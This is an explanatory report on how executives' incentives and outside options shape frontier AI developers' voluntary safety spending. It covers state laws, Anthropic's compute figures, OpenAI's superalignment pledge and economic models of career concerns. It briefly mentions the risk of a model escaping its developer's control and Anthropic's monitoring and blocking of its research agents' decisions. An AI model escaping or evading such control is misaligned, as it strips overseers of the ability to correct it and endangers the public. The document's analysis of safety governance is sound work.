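# How executives' incentives and outside options affect AI developers' voluntary safety spending

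## What is voluntary safety spending, and who decides on it?

Voluntary safety spending is the money, computing power and staff time that an artificial intelligence (AI) developer uses, or the revenue it gives up, to reduce harm from its AI beyond what law or contracts require. The developers that matter most here are the few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, that train frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models. Some of the harms are very large. California's *SB 53* (2025), a law on frontier models, defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incidents it lists include a model giving expert-level help with a biological weapon and a model escaping its developer's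 control.

Legislators have mostly left the amount of this spending to the companies, so a small number of people decide it. Their decisions may depend on how much of their wealth is tied to the company, who could dismiss them, what competitors are doing, and what their outside options are. An outside option is economists' term for the best alternative to a person's present job, such as another post, a new company or retirement on existing wealth.

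### The forms that spending takes

Computing power is the form of safety spending most particular to AI. A developer has a limited number of chips, and a chip running a safety experiment can't train the next model or serve customers at the same time. Staff time is the more familiar form, and it includes the work of researchers who study how models fail, engineers who build safeguards, and analysts who watch for misuse.

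A developer can to some extent substitute computing power for safety staff. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes a demonstration that Anthropic published in April 2026, in which nine copies of its model Claude worked in parallel on an open-ended safety research problem. The copies closed 97% of the performance gap on the task over 800 cumulative hours, using roughly $18,000 of computing power, while two human researchers closed 23% in a week. The result comes from the company that sells the model and concerns one task with a measurable score, so it is weak evidence about safety research in general. But it suggests that the number of safety staff is an unreliable measure of effort.

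Outside testing means letting independent experts assess a model or the evidence about it. The fees may matter less to a developer than the risk of a public verdict against it. For example, METR (2026), a non-profit that measures what AI models can do, reviewed part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and judged that the report did not adequately support its own conclusion. METR found that a survey on the use of Anthropic's models provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, partly because of the sample size and the framing of the questions.

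The last form is revenue that a developer gives up when it delays a model or restricts its use. Suppose a new model would earn $500 million a month and the company holds it back for two months of further tests. The delay costs up to $1 billion, less whatever customers spend on the older model in the meantime. Forgone revenue may therefore be the largest of the four forms in some years. It is also the hardest to measure, because no invoice records it and outsiders cannot easily tell what caused a delay. A company that is short of chips or still fixing ordinary faults has an incentive to describe the wait as caution.

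### Whose losses the spending prevents

Much of what a developer might call safety work protects its own sales. Customers leave a service that breaks down or leaks their data, so a company has commercial reasons to prevent both. The Next Web, for example, mentions an analysis of a check that would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer service. Other work mostly benefits people who have no dealings with the company. Training a model to refuse to help make a nerve agent protects possible victims, most of whom will never pay for a subscription.

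In practice the two kinds are hard to separate. For example, the same locks and engineers protect a model's weights, the numerical parameters that determine how it turns inputs into outputs, from both rival companies and criminals. A rival that copied the weights could use the model to compete with the developer, which would bear the loss, while a criminal group could strip out the safeguards and harm strangers.

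A developer's accounts record the same amount for safety spending whether or not it required a motive beyond profit. Suppose the security programme costs $50 million a year. If it prevents $60 million of expected losses to the developer, a company that cared only about profit would pay for it, and outsiders would also benefit. If it prevents only $20 million of the developer's expected losses but $200 million of harm to others, the company would need another motive to pay for it.

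In principle, the sacrifice a developer makes for outsiders is the difference between what it spends on safety and what it would spend if it considered only its own profits. Nobody can observe the second amount, so a large safety budget is weak evidence about the motives of the people who approved it. Self-interest also motivates safety spending only up to a limit, because a company can lose no more than everything it has, while a catastrophe could cause others far greater losses. Harm beyond that limit adds nothing to the company's own expected loss.

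### Where the legal duty ends

As of December 2026, the law requires the largest AI developers to adopt safety rules and disclose risks, but largely lets them decide what those rules say. California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026 (DLA Piper, *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models*, 2025). Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Each must publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", the statute's term for a frontier safety policy, which sets out which model capabilities trigger which safeguards. It must also summarise its risk assessments when it releases a model and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. The developer chooses the thresholds and safeguards, and the law sets no minimum budget. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase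 of AI regulation* (2026) describes parts of the European Union's AI Act in general terms as also requiring developers to assess and disclose how they identify, evaluate and manage risks, which leaves them considerable room to decide how much to spend. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act does not take effect until January 1, 2027 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). The amending bill closely follows California's law but requires a framework "in detail" and incident reports within 72 hours (New York State Senate, *An Act to amend the general business law*, 2026). Illinois' SB 315 is the first state law to require independent safety audits (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*). Its disclosure and whistleblower duties begin on January 1, 2027, and its framework and audit duties a year later (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts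 Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). Until then, no state requires an outside audit. California's legislators dropped that idea, along with a mandatory "kill switch" for certain AI (Steptoe, *California is instituting new compliance obligations under the first AI safety act*). Congress had passed no comprehensive AI law as of December 2 (Keith, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, 2026).

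A developer's own decisions can change which safeguards are voluntary. Under SB 53, a large developer faces a civil penalty if it breaks its own framework, so a safeguard it adopted freely becomes compulsory once it appears there. This gives a cautious lawyer a reason to keep the framework's promises modest. The developer can make a safeguard voluntary again by removing it from the framework, provided it publishes any material change, with a justification, within 30 days.

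California's maximum penalty is only $1 million per violation, at most 0.2% of a year's revenue for any company large enough for these duties to apply. Having to justify a retreat in public may matter more to a company than the fine. According to Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) in *Trust but Verify*, SB 53 intentionally relies on companies, which hold much of the technical expertise, to devise their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, while giving public bodies powers to check their claims. Even if that checking works well, the company still makes the first decision on how much to spend on safety.

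### The chain of decision inside a company

A decision about safety typically starts with an internal safety group, which tests a model, judges the danger and recommends a safeguard, more testing or a delay. The chief executive controls the budget, the allocation of chips and the release date, and can accept or override the recommendation. The board of directors appoints and can dismiss the chief executive, and may reserve certain decisions for itself. The owners with enough votes elect the board. If a founder runs the company and also holds most of the votes, the board supervises someone who can replace its members. Some AI developers are structured differently, for instance as public benefit corporations, whose directors must balance the owners' financial interests against the interests of other people and a stated public purpose.

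Directors rarely test models, so their oversight depends on what management tells them as well as on their formal power. SB 53 gives them a second source of information. It requires large developers to let employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents report anonymously if they believe in good faith that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public. The company must share these reports with its officers and directors at least once a quarter, but not with an officer or director whom the report accuses. In Illinois, the May 2026 text of SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, before final passage, requires the yearly audit to assess whether the developer has designated and empowered senior staff to carry out its safety rules. California's statute names no officer who must approve a release, so a company can meet all its disclosure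 duties and still let one person decide.

### Managers, owners and everyone else

Economists call the difficulty with such chains an agency problem, a conflict that arises when managers who act for owners have interests of their own. Owners cannot watch every decision, and managers know more about the business than owners do. A chief executive may therefore expand the company for prestige, or avoid a sound but risky project because its failure would end a comfortable job.

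Career concerns are one source of such conflicts. The term refers to how hopes of future jobs and fear of losing the present one affect a manager's decisions. These concerns can raise or lower safety spending, depending on who will later judge the manager's record and what they will be able to see of it. An executive who wants to be known for successful products may hurry a release, while one who expects the next employer to value a reputation for care may pay for another month of tests.

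Research on ordinary firms has examined these forces through corporate social responsibility (CSR), a firm's voluntary attention to the interests of employees, communities, the environment and others besides its owners. Flammer and Kacperczyk (2019), in *Corporate social responsibility as a defense against knowledge spillovers*, use a similar definition and stress that CSR includes more than philanthropy. They also defend the view that CSR benefits the firm, one of the two main views of why firms do it. They argue that employees with valuable knowledge are less inclined to leave a responsible employer for a rival, and less inclined to pass on its secrets if they do leave.

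Part of Flammer and Kacperczyk's evidence comes from experiments in which they randomly assigned participants to imaginary employers, some of which practised CSR. They then told participants that they had moved to a rival firm and asked whether they would hand over their old employer's client list. Participants whose former employer had practised CSR were significantly less likely to say they would. The experiments support the claim that CSR can earn loyalty, but the employers and client list were hypothetical, and the results cannot show that the loyalty is worth more to the owners than the CSR costs.

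The rival view treats CSR as an instance of the agency problem. On this view, managers spend the owners' money on CSR because they enjoy being known as generous and because donations bring them invitations, gratitude and perhaps a better position later. Both views predict that firms will spend on CSR, so the spending alone doesn't show which is right. Their predictions differ when owners gain more control over managers. Owners should cut CSR if it is a perk, but if it raises profits they should keep it, or demand more where managers had neglected it. Both views can also be true of different items in the same budget.

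Both views concern whether the spending is good for owners and leave out its effects on outsiders, which is a serious gap for AI safety. When a chief executive spends more on preventing a catastrophe than the owners would like, the owners have an agency problem, but everyone else benefits. A reform that makes managers more faithful to owners could therefore lower safety spending, even if it improves the company's management in every other respect.

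### What CSR research can lend to the question

This research is useful because nothing closer to voluntary safety spending offers comparable data. CSR resembles such spending in the ways that matter for incentives: senior managers choose it, the law does not require it, and part of the benefit goes to people outside the firm. Rating agencies have scored firms on CSR for years, so Flammer and Kacperczyk could use the Kinder, Lydenberg and Domini (KLD) index to compare firms across US states whose courts, at different times between 1991 and 2013, changed the rules on employees moving to rivals. There are too few frontier AI developers, and most are too young, for a comparison of that kind.

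The analogy's main weakness is that CSR ratings cover matters such as charity, workplace policy and the environment, rather than how far a firm has reduced the chance of a catastrophic accident. An executive can take credit for a new childcare benefit within weeks, but nobody sees an averted catastrophe, and the danger may arise only after the executive has left. Holding back a model also costs a developer sales of its main product, whereas a firm can usually fund charity without changing what it sells. An executive seeking a good reputation might even expand visible programs while cutting safety work that nobody sees, and the firm's CSR rating would improve.

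## How much do AI developers spend on safety?

About 6% of the computing power that Anthropic used for AI research and development (R&D) between July 13 and 20, 2026, went to safety work, according to its September 2026 post *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. The Indian Express' *Claude now leads a quarter of Anthropic’s work on next-generation AI* called the post one of the most detailed public views of how leading AI companies develop their technology. But the figure covers only one company's computing power in one week, and leaves out salaries, outside testing and the revenue lost to delays.

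### What Anthropic counted

Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026) gives three examples of what Anthropic means by safety work. Alignment research aims to make a model's behaviour match what people intend, interpretability research studies how a model works internally, and evaluation tests a model for dangerous abilities or conduct. These examples leave unclear whether monitoring counts, though it also takes computing power at Anthropic's scale. In August, Anthropic had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering at any one time, and it screened more than a billion of their decisions, blocking about one in 47,000.

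Many projects make a model both safer and more capable. For example, training a model to follow instructions precisely reduces accidents and is also something customers will pay for. According to The Indian Express, Anthropic counted computing power as capability work if it advanced safety and capability equally, and so called its figures conservative. This rule guards against the most obvious way to inflate the safety share, which is to relabel ordinary product research as safety, but someone at the company must still judge whether a project's benefits are equal or lean towards safety.

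Safety's share was higher, at 12%, for the R&D computing power that AI agents directed. If the 6% includes the agents' work, agents cannot have used much more than half of Anthropic's R&D computing power, because 12% of half is 6% of the whole. If they used a quarter, safety would have taken 4% of the rest. One possible reason for the gap is that the largest training runs, which use many chips to give a model new abilities, mostly fall outside the agents' work.

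Anthropic cautions that safety research usually needs less computing power than training a frontier model, as Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026) also notes. A safety researcher may spend a month studying one small model, while a colleague's training run occupies thousands of chips. A developer that devotes a low share of its computing power to safety may therefore still have many safety researchers, or those researchers may be short of chips, and the percentage alone is not enough to tell which. Measuring only a single week adds uncertainty, because a large training run that happened to start that week would have lowered the safety share even if nobody had cut any safety project.

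News coverage can get these details wrong. In *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, Ghaffary reported for Bloomberg that between 6% and 12% of Anthropic's computing resources went to safety monitoring. The figure is a share of research computing power, not all computing power, and it covers a broad category of research rather than monitoring. Because Anthropic also uses many chips to serve customers, a reader could considerably overestimate its safety spending.

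Anthropic expects its measurements to change if AI developers coordinate on slowing development. This implies that the July figure partly reflects what competitors were doing, so it is an imperfect guide to what Anthropic's leaders would choose if rivals faced the same limits.

### How the denominator changes the share

In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) give a detailed but hypothetical breakdown of how a developer uses its computing power. They work at the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development and wants developers to slow it down. In their example, 64% of computing power goes to R&D that improves the models' capabilities, 4% to other R&D, and 4% to safeguard classifiers, which are programs that check customers' requests and the model's answers for misuse. The rest serves customers or sits idle.

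The same developer can report a safety share of 4%, 6% or 8% from these numbers, depending on what it counts. Safety research uses 4% of all computing power. Research of all kinds uses 68%, so safety's share of research computing power is about 6% (4 out of 68), close to Anthropic's figure. If the developer counts the classifiers as well as safety research, the share of all computing power is 8%.

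Counting employees produces another set of estimates. Suppose this developer has 5,000 employees, of whom 150 do safety research, 100 watch for misuse and 250 protect the company's systems and model weights from theft. Suppose also that the security staff use almost no computing power.

| What counts as safety | Share of research computing power | Share of all computing power | Share of staff |
|---|---|---|---|
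| Safety research | 6% | 4% | 3% |
| Safety research and misuse monitoring | 11% | 8% | 5% |
| Safety research, misuse monitoring and security | 11% | 8% | 10% |

The lower two rows of the first column include the classifiers in both the research total and the safety total. The company could truthfully claim any share from 3% to 11% without changing what it does. It could also report growth that didn't happen by changing its method from year to year.

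The best denominator depends on the question. Research computing power is best for asking how a developer divides its efforts between making models more capable and making them safer. Total spending is better for judging how much the owners sacrifice, because it includes everything they could have had instead. Comparing companies is harder still, because Google and Meta run their AI laboratories inside groups with large advertising businesses, and their total computing power includes chips that select advertisements. A fair comparison with Anthropic would have to leave those chips out.

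A share of research computing power has a further weakness as a target, because a developer can raise it by doing less capabilities research. Larsen and Dean also describe their imaginary company after a deliberate slowdown. Capabilities R&D has fallen to 19% of all computing power and other R&D has risen to 11%, which lifts other R&D from 6% of research computing power to about 37%. Part of that rise comes simply from the cut in capabilities R&D. If the company had kept other R&D at 4% of all computing power and moved all the freed chips to serving customers, the share would still have risen to about 17%. People who want AI development to slow down would welcome that change, but it would not increase safety research.

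Larsen and Dean count computing power as capabilities work if its use improves capabilities at all, even when it also improves safety. Under Anthropic's less strict rule, a project that mostly reduces danger but slightly improves the model could count as safety. The work Larsen and Dean don't count as capabilities is a broader category than safety, since some research that leaves capabilities unchanged may have nothing to do with preventing harm.

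### What the accounts add

Converting a percentage of spending into dollars requires a total. According to a Wall Street Journal report on Anthropic's draft prospectus, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter thezvi, the company spent $7.3 billion on computing capacity in 2025 and had revenue of $4.6 billion. Its operating expenses that year were reportedly about $12.65 billion, so computing capacity made up some 58% of them.

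As a rough estimate from these totals, if Anthropic had used all its 2025 computing power for R&D and given safety the same 6% as in the sample week of 2026, safety computing would have cost about $440 million, or 3.5% of operating expenses. Some of that computing power served customers, however. If half of it did, the estimate falls to about $220 million, or 1.7%. Both estimates assume that the sample week's share also applied in 2025, and neither includes salaries. The company spent more on computing capacity in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025, so the same percentage would now be a much larger sum.

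Including salaries could considerably change estimates of safety spending. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees at the end of September 2026, so each 1% of its staff is about 53 people. Ordinary accounting categories do little to show which employees work on safety, because a category such as research and development combines the pay of people who train new models with that of people who test them for danger.

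Anthropic's prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on October 26, describes the returns on the company's safety costs as uncertain and notes that these costs compete with computing power and staff for funds. Companies include such warnings partly to protect themselves from lawsuits by disappointed investors, so the warnings are weak evidence of how managers would choose in a particular case. But the warnings and Anthropic's status as a public benefit corporation do give buyers of the shares notice that some of the company's money may go to work that never earns a profit.

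Mowshowitz read the filing closely and concluded that Anthropic was playing down both the danger of its technology and its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. This is one commentator's judgement, but the incentive he points to is real. Investors may pay less for a company that promises expensive caution, while the readers of a public post about safety may favor such a promise. Specific amounts are therefore probably better evidence of how much Anthropic would give up than the tone of either document.

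Cash does not seem to be the immediate constraint on Anthropic's safety spending. On June 30, 2026, the company held $112.4 billion in cash and cash equivalents and $19.3 billion in short-term investments. A few hundred million dollars for safety computing would be well under 1% of those holdings. But Anthropic has also agreed to pay around $450 billion for cloud computing over the next seven to ten years, more than three times its holdings. It cannot cancel most of those agreements, and it needs rapidly growing revenue to meet them. A manager worried about the next payment may therefore prefer to use the company's chips for work that brings in sales rather than for safety, even when the company has enough cash for both.

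### OpenAI's 20% pledge

OpenAI made the best-known promise about safety spending. In July 2023 it announced a superalignment team, led by its co-founder Ilya Sutskever and the researcher Jan Leike, to work out how people could control AI systems much more capable than themselves. OpenAI pledged to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by that month to this problem over the next four years.

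OpenAI's pledge was smaller than it may have sounded because it covered 20% of the computing power the company had secured by July 2023, and the company kept buying more. If its total computing power later grew tenfold, the pledged amount would be only 2% of the new total. The four-year period also let OpenAI put off most of the allocation without formally breaking its word.

Sutskever and Leike both left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote publicly that his team had at times struggled to get computing power. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied to Leike and agreed that the company had a lot more to do. The magazine Fortune then reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that the team had never received the promised share and that the company had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. In August 2024, Altman wrote that OpenAI was committed to allocating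 at least 20% of its computing resources to safety efforts across the whole company.

Altman presented this as the same commitment, but the wording had changed. "Safety efforts across the entire company" could include misuse classifiers and routine pre-release tests, which the company would need for commercial reasons anyway. OpenAI could therefore keep the 2024 version in full while giving long-term research on controlling advanced AI much less than its researchers had expected. The promise was also no longer explicitly limited to computing resources secured by July 2023, which could make it larger. The reports about the original team came largely from former employees and unnamed sources, some of whom may have had grievances. Leike's complaint carries more weight than most because he led the team, knew first-hand what it received and made the complaint under his own name.

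### Checking a developer's figures

Regular, audited figures would have settled much of this dispute. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) proposes that developers regularly report how they use their computing power and that independent auditors check the reports. Lifland also belongs to the AI Futures Project and wants the disclosures mainly as a step towards slowing AI development. To study executives' incentives, outsiders need comparable figures over time for the share of computing power used for safety, which these reports would provide. A researcher could then see whether a company's share fell after a rival's release or a change of chief executive.

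In Larsen and Dean's version, a developer first logs every job run on its chips, including the user, the model and the chip-hours. It then converts hours on different chips into a common unit, such as the equivalent hours on an H100, a widely used Nvidia chip. AI systems and staff sort the jobs into capabilities work and everything else, and the company publishes the totals. Larsen and Dean stress that they published quickly and are not very confident in any given detail.

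An auditor would have to check that the chips it can see are doing what the developer claims, and that the developer has no others. The second check is probably harder. A log of one data centre can be accurate while the company trains a model in another.

Even if a developer logs its work honestly, someone still has to classify it. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, think the boundary is too fuzzy for any definition to track which work really improves capabilities. They would count doubtful cases as capabilities work, because they think missing research that speeds up AI is much worse than including some that doesn't. They also treat activities that need little computing power as negligible. Both choices make sense for limiting the pace of development, but using them to measure safety effort would understate it, because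 careful safety research often falls near the boundary or needs little computing power.

AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposes that developers devote a minimum share of computing power to safety and publish all the code and results it produces, with limited exceptions. A company would then have little reason to label capability research as safety, because its competitors could copy whatever it found. The rule would need exceptions because some safety work, such as testing whether a model can help design a pathogen, is dangerous to publish, but a company could use a generous exception to hide commercial research.

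As a partial step in this direction, Anthropic plans to give independent evaluators from several organisations access to internal systems and data comparable to what its own risk assessment teams have, and to let them monitor measurements such as the division of computing power. This would be a real improvement on a company's unsupported word if the evaluators can publish their disagreements. METR's review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report illustrates what outsiders can add. Its objections to the company's survey of model use included the granularity of the questions and the difficulty METR had in earlier research getting calibrated answers to similar surveys. The second objection would also apply to any safety figure that relied on employees' estimates of how they divided their time. Computer logs avoid that difficulty but leave out the hours people spend thinking, reading and arguing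 about a release.

### Gradings as a substitute for spending data

Where spending data are missing, outsiders often turn to report cards. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that campaigns for stronger controls on advanced AI, grades developers in its AI Safety Index, based partly on a questionnaire it sends them. The Winter 2025 questionnaire includes a section on whistleblowing, which covers the protections for a company's current full-time employees. It defines a whistleblowing function to include the structure, personnel, processes and resources behind it, and companies can add explanations and links to public documents.

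Questions like these can identify useful practices that a budget would miss. A well-protected employee who reports a concealed test result might prevent more harm than another thousand chips, and the protection costs very little. But for the same reason, the grade is a poor proxy for spending. As with a CSR rating, a developer could improve its grade through a cheap and visible step, such as adopting a whistleblowing policy, while cutting its safety research. Another could double the computing power it gives to that research without improving its grade, if the graders didn't ask about it.

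Companies that answer questions fully may get better grades than companies that do the same work but say less. Answers about policies are easier to check than claims about effort because an outsider can read the policies, but a written policy is only indirect evidence of whether managers follow it. The overall grade also depends on how the graders weight each subject.

Companies also publish evidence about their own safety work. OpenAI said in September 2026 that it would regularly report unexpected or unauthorised behaviour by its models, and it disclosed six cases that week. Anthropic (2026) plans to publish an annual public benefit report assessing its progress towards goals that include solving the technical problems of AI safety. Such reports can show better than a budget whether safeguards work, since money may go to research that fails. But they are less useful for detecting a change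 in priorities. A company that cut its safety research today might report no additional failures for a year or more, because the research concerned future models or fewer people were looking for problems.

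## Why would a leader's outside options affect safety spending?

A chief executive's outside option can affect safety spending while the executive is still in the job. It determines how much the executive would lose by being dismissed, and future employers may judge the executive by what the present company does. Economists worked out most of this reasoning for ordinary managers. Fama (1980), in *Agency Problems and the Theory of the Firm*, argued that the job market disciplines managers of large companies more than shareholders do. Shareholders spread their money over many firms and have little reason to watch any one closely, but a manager has only one career, and other employers base their offers partly on how well the manager's firm has done.

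Fama was concerned with losses to a firm's investors. Safety spending also protects strangers, and a future employer may or may not care about them. A leader's outside options could therefore raise or lower safety spending, through four mechanisms.

### Spending as a signal to future employers

Holmstrom (1999) turned Fama's idea into a formal model in *Managerial Incentive Problems*, first written in 1982. A manager's output each year is the sum of talent, effort and luck. Employers see only the total, and they set each year's wage in advance, based on the talent they infer from past output. The manager earns no bonus but works hard anyway, because a good year raises later wages. Employers expect this effort and allow for it when they judge talent, but the manager still has to keep it up, because they would mistake a year of low effort for a lack of talent.

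The incentive is strongest when employers know least about the manager. For example, if talent never changes and employers start with information as precise as one year's results, the first year's results get a weight of 1/2 in their updated estimate of the manager's talent. The second year's results get 1/3, and the tenth year's get 1/11. *Corrigendum to “Managerial Incentive Problems”* (Heinsalu, 2018) corrects some mathematical errors in the original paper but leaves its results qualitatively unchanged.

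A leader could use safety spending, like effort, to influence what outsiders believe. According to a Drexel University summary of research on chief executives' job prospects, a good corporate social responsibility (CSR) record may signal integrity and skill at balancing owners' interests against other people's. The research paper, *Corporate social performance and the managerial labor market*, found that chief executives who left firms with better social performance were more likely to find a new executive post, to move to a larger public firm and to earn more there. It covered departures from US public companies between 1993 and 2012 and followed the executives' careers up to 2016, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Can Socially Responsible CEOs Find Better Jobs?* (2020). This is good evidence that a CSR record and later job offers are correlated, but weaker evidence that one causes the other,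 since a capable executive might produce both.

New chief executives also publicise CSR more. In a study described by George Mason University (2023), a one-standard-deviation fall in a chief executive's tenure was associated with up to 13.6% more CSR disclosure. The effect was larger at firms that analysts and journalists watched closely, as would be expected if disclosure were a signal. But disclosure costs much less than the work it describes, so this is weak evidence that new chief executives do more CSR.

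A leader's concern for reputation can lead to too much safety spending as well as too little. Fama observed that a young economist may gain more from a good article, through reputation, than the article is worth to its publisher. Holmstrom gives the example of students who work hard for grades even if nothing they learn makes them more productive. Similarly, an AI leader might fund a prominent safety institute that reduces little risk. A leader who hopes to work for someone who values fast releases might instead spend too little on safety.

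Career concerns may also make a leader avoid informative tests. In the second half of his paper, Holmstrom considers a manager who proposes investments and whose talent affects whether they succeed. A risk-averse manager dislikes projects that would reveal that talent accurately and prefers those whose failure might have an outside cause. The manager can claim that no worthwhile project was available, and nobody can prove otherwise. A rigorous outside evaluation of a model's safeguards is such a revealing project, so the leader who approved the safeguards might prefer a vaguer test, even if the rigorous one cost no more.

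### A good fallback against pressure from investors

Corporate social responsibility is often explained as a way to raise profits or as a perk for managers. Bénabou and Tirole (2010), in *Individual and Corporate Social Responsibility*, add a third explanation: customers, employees or investors may want the firm to do good on their behalf and accept higher prices, lower pay or lower returns in exchange. If managers are following their own wishes and investors care only about returns, they think managers need some protection from dismissal before they can give on a large scale.

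A good outside option can partly replace that protection by reducing what an executive would lose if dismissed, though it doesn't make dismissal less likely. Suppose a chief executive values the current job at $100 million and the best alternative at $40 million. Holding back a model for more tests would annoy investors and raise the chance of dismissal by 10 percentage points. The expected cost to the executive is 10% of the $60 million difference, or $6 million. If the alternative were worth $90 million, the expected cost would be $1 million. An executive willing to give up at most $3 million personally to prevent the possible harm would hold the model back only with the better alternative.

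Evidence on protection from dismissal gives this mechanism little support. Fabrizi, Mallin and Michelon, in *The role of CEO's personal incentives in driving corporate social responsibility*, studied 597 US firms between 2005 and 2009. They measured a chief executive's power by combining length of tenure with whether the executive also chaired the board. Firms at the upper quartile of this measure had only 1% more CSR than firms at the lower quartile, and the link was not statistically significant with a different set of CSR ratings. Even a strong link would have had another possible explanation, since powerful executives may court employees and local communities to make a hostile takeover harder.

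### The same fallback against a safety-minded board

A leader with a fallback is freer to ignore whoever can fire them, but the fallback itself gives them no reason to be careful. At some companies, the board that can fire the chief executive might want more caution than the chief executive does.

With the same figures, a better outside option can also lower safety spending. Suppose skipping a test would let the executive release a model before a rival, which the executive would pay $3 million for the prestige of doing, but would raise the chance that the board dismisses the executive by 10 percentage points. With a $40 million alternative, the expected cost of skipping the test is $6 million, so the executive runs it, but with a $90 million alternative the expected cost is $1 million, so the executive skips it. A better outside option therefore raises safety spending if the leader is more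 cautious than the people who could dismiss them, and lowers it if the leader is less cautious.

A leader with a good offer elsewhere can also threaten to resign. The threat is more effective if important staff would follow, because the board then has to weigh the value of a safety test against losing much of the company. The directors may never vote on the test if they expect to lose the leader over it.

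Directors also have careers to consider. Fama describes outside directors as professional referees whose value in their own job market depends on how well they oversee managers. These career concerns would encourage caution if companies sought directors who had stopped a dangerous release, but they would make a board easier to overrule if companies preferred directors who get along with chief executives.

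### A short expected stay

Some safety spending produces benefits within weeks. For example, a filter that stops customers from misusing a model can prevent a scandal in its first month. Research on controlling much more capable models may help only years later, and a leader who expects to leave before then has less reason to fund it.

A research programme might cost a company $100 million now and save it $160 million of losses in five years. If the chief executive has a 5% chance of leaving each year, the chance of still being there in five years is about 77%, and the expected saving during the executive's tenure is about $124 million. If the yearly chance of leaving is 20%, those figures fall to about 33% and $52 million. An executive who counts only what happens during that tenure would approve the programme in the first case and reject it in the second, though it is worth the same to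 the company in both. An executive who keeps shares after leaving would also count part of the later saving.

Fama thought that later wages could correct much of this neglect. Under what he called ex post settling up, a manager who does poor work today earns lower wages in later years, including at other firms. In his example, a fixed fraction of each year's result carries into the next year's wage, a smaller fraction into the year after, and so on until the manager has borne the whole amount. If the first fraction is one half, a manager with three working years left bears 87.5% of it. If results are so noisy that employers revise their estimate of the manager by only a tenth, making the first fraction one tenth, the manager bears only 27% over those three years.

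Both conditions are a problem for long-term safety research. Its results are very noisy, since a catastrophe may never happen even if nobody works to prevent it, and a leader who can afford to retire may have few working years left. In Fama's account, moving to another firm is less of a problem than retiring, because the new employer sets pay using the same record. But employers can adjust pay only for results they can trace to the leader, and they may blame the wrong person if the harm occurs after a successor has taken over.

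Bénabou and Tirole are less optimistic that career concerns discipline managers. Boards decide whether to keep a manager partly on recent results, so career concerns bias managers towards the short term. One of their examples is a firm that saves money on safety or pollution control, which raises profits now but leaves it exposed to later lawsuits, boycotts and clean-up costs.

Evidence is mixed on whether departing executives neglect investments that pay off slowly. Fabrizi and colleagues cite Dechow and Sloan (1991), who found that chief executives in research-intensive industries spent less on R&D in their final years. But in their own sample, Fabrizi and colleagues found no fall in corporate social responsibility (CSR) in a chief executive's last year. CSR ratings may change too slowly to show a fall, or departing executives may care about how people will remember them.

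### A simple model of the leader's choice

The following model is an illustration with invented numbers, not an estimate for any company. Let s be the percentage of its budget that a developer spends on safety. V(s) is the resulting value of the firm, and W(s) is the value of the outside offer the leader would get. The stake a measures how strongly the firm's value affects the leader's wealth, and m, between 0 and 1, is the weight the leader puts on leaving. The leader chooses s to maximise

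(1 − m)·a·V(s) + m·W(s).

At the best choice, a little more spending brings the leader no further gain, so (1 − m)·a·V′(s) + m·W′(s) = 0. Here V′(s) and W′(s) are the changes in V and W from a little more spending. A small increase in m changes the left side by W′(s) − a·V′(s). A higher m therefore raises s exactly when W′(s) exceeds a·V′(s), that is, when a little more safety spending improves the outside offer by more than it improves the leader's stake in the firm. (This assumes that the extra gain shrinks as spending rises, as it does below.)

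For the example, let V = 100 − (s − 4)² and W = k·s. The firm is then worth most when it spends 4% on safety. If k is positive, outside employers reward caution, and if it is negative, they reward speed. The leader's choice is

s = 4 + mk / (2(1 − m)a).

| Outside employers reward | Stake a | Weight on leaving m | Safety spending s | Fall in firm value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caution (k = 6) | 1 | 0.1 | 4.33 | 0.11 |
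| Caution (k = 6) | 1 | 0.3 | 5.29 | 1.65 |
| Speed (k = −6) | 1 | 0.1 | 3.67 | 0.11 |
| Speed (k = −6) | 1 | 0.3 | 2.71 | 1.65 |
| Caution (k = 6) | 2 | 0.3 | 4.64 | 0.41 |

When m rises from 0.1 to 0.3, safety spending rises by almost one percentage point if the outside market rewards caution and falls by the same amount if it rewards speed. The owners lose equally either way, but people outside the firm are safer in the first case and in more danger in the second.

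A larger stake in the firm weakens the effect of outside options. Doubling the stake halves the gap between the leader's choice and 4%, the best amount for the owners. That protects the public if outside employers reward speed, but it reduces safety spending if they reward caution. Nothing in the model implies that 4% is enough for everyone else.

Research on ordinary firms is consistent with the idea that a larger stake leads executives to spend closer to what owners want. In Fabrizi and colleagues' sample, doubling executives' share-based incentives from a relatively low level was associated with 15% less corporate social responsibility (CSR). That fits the model if the firms had been spending more on CSR than was best for their owners.

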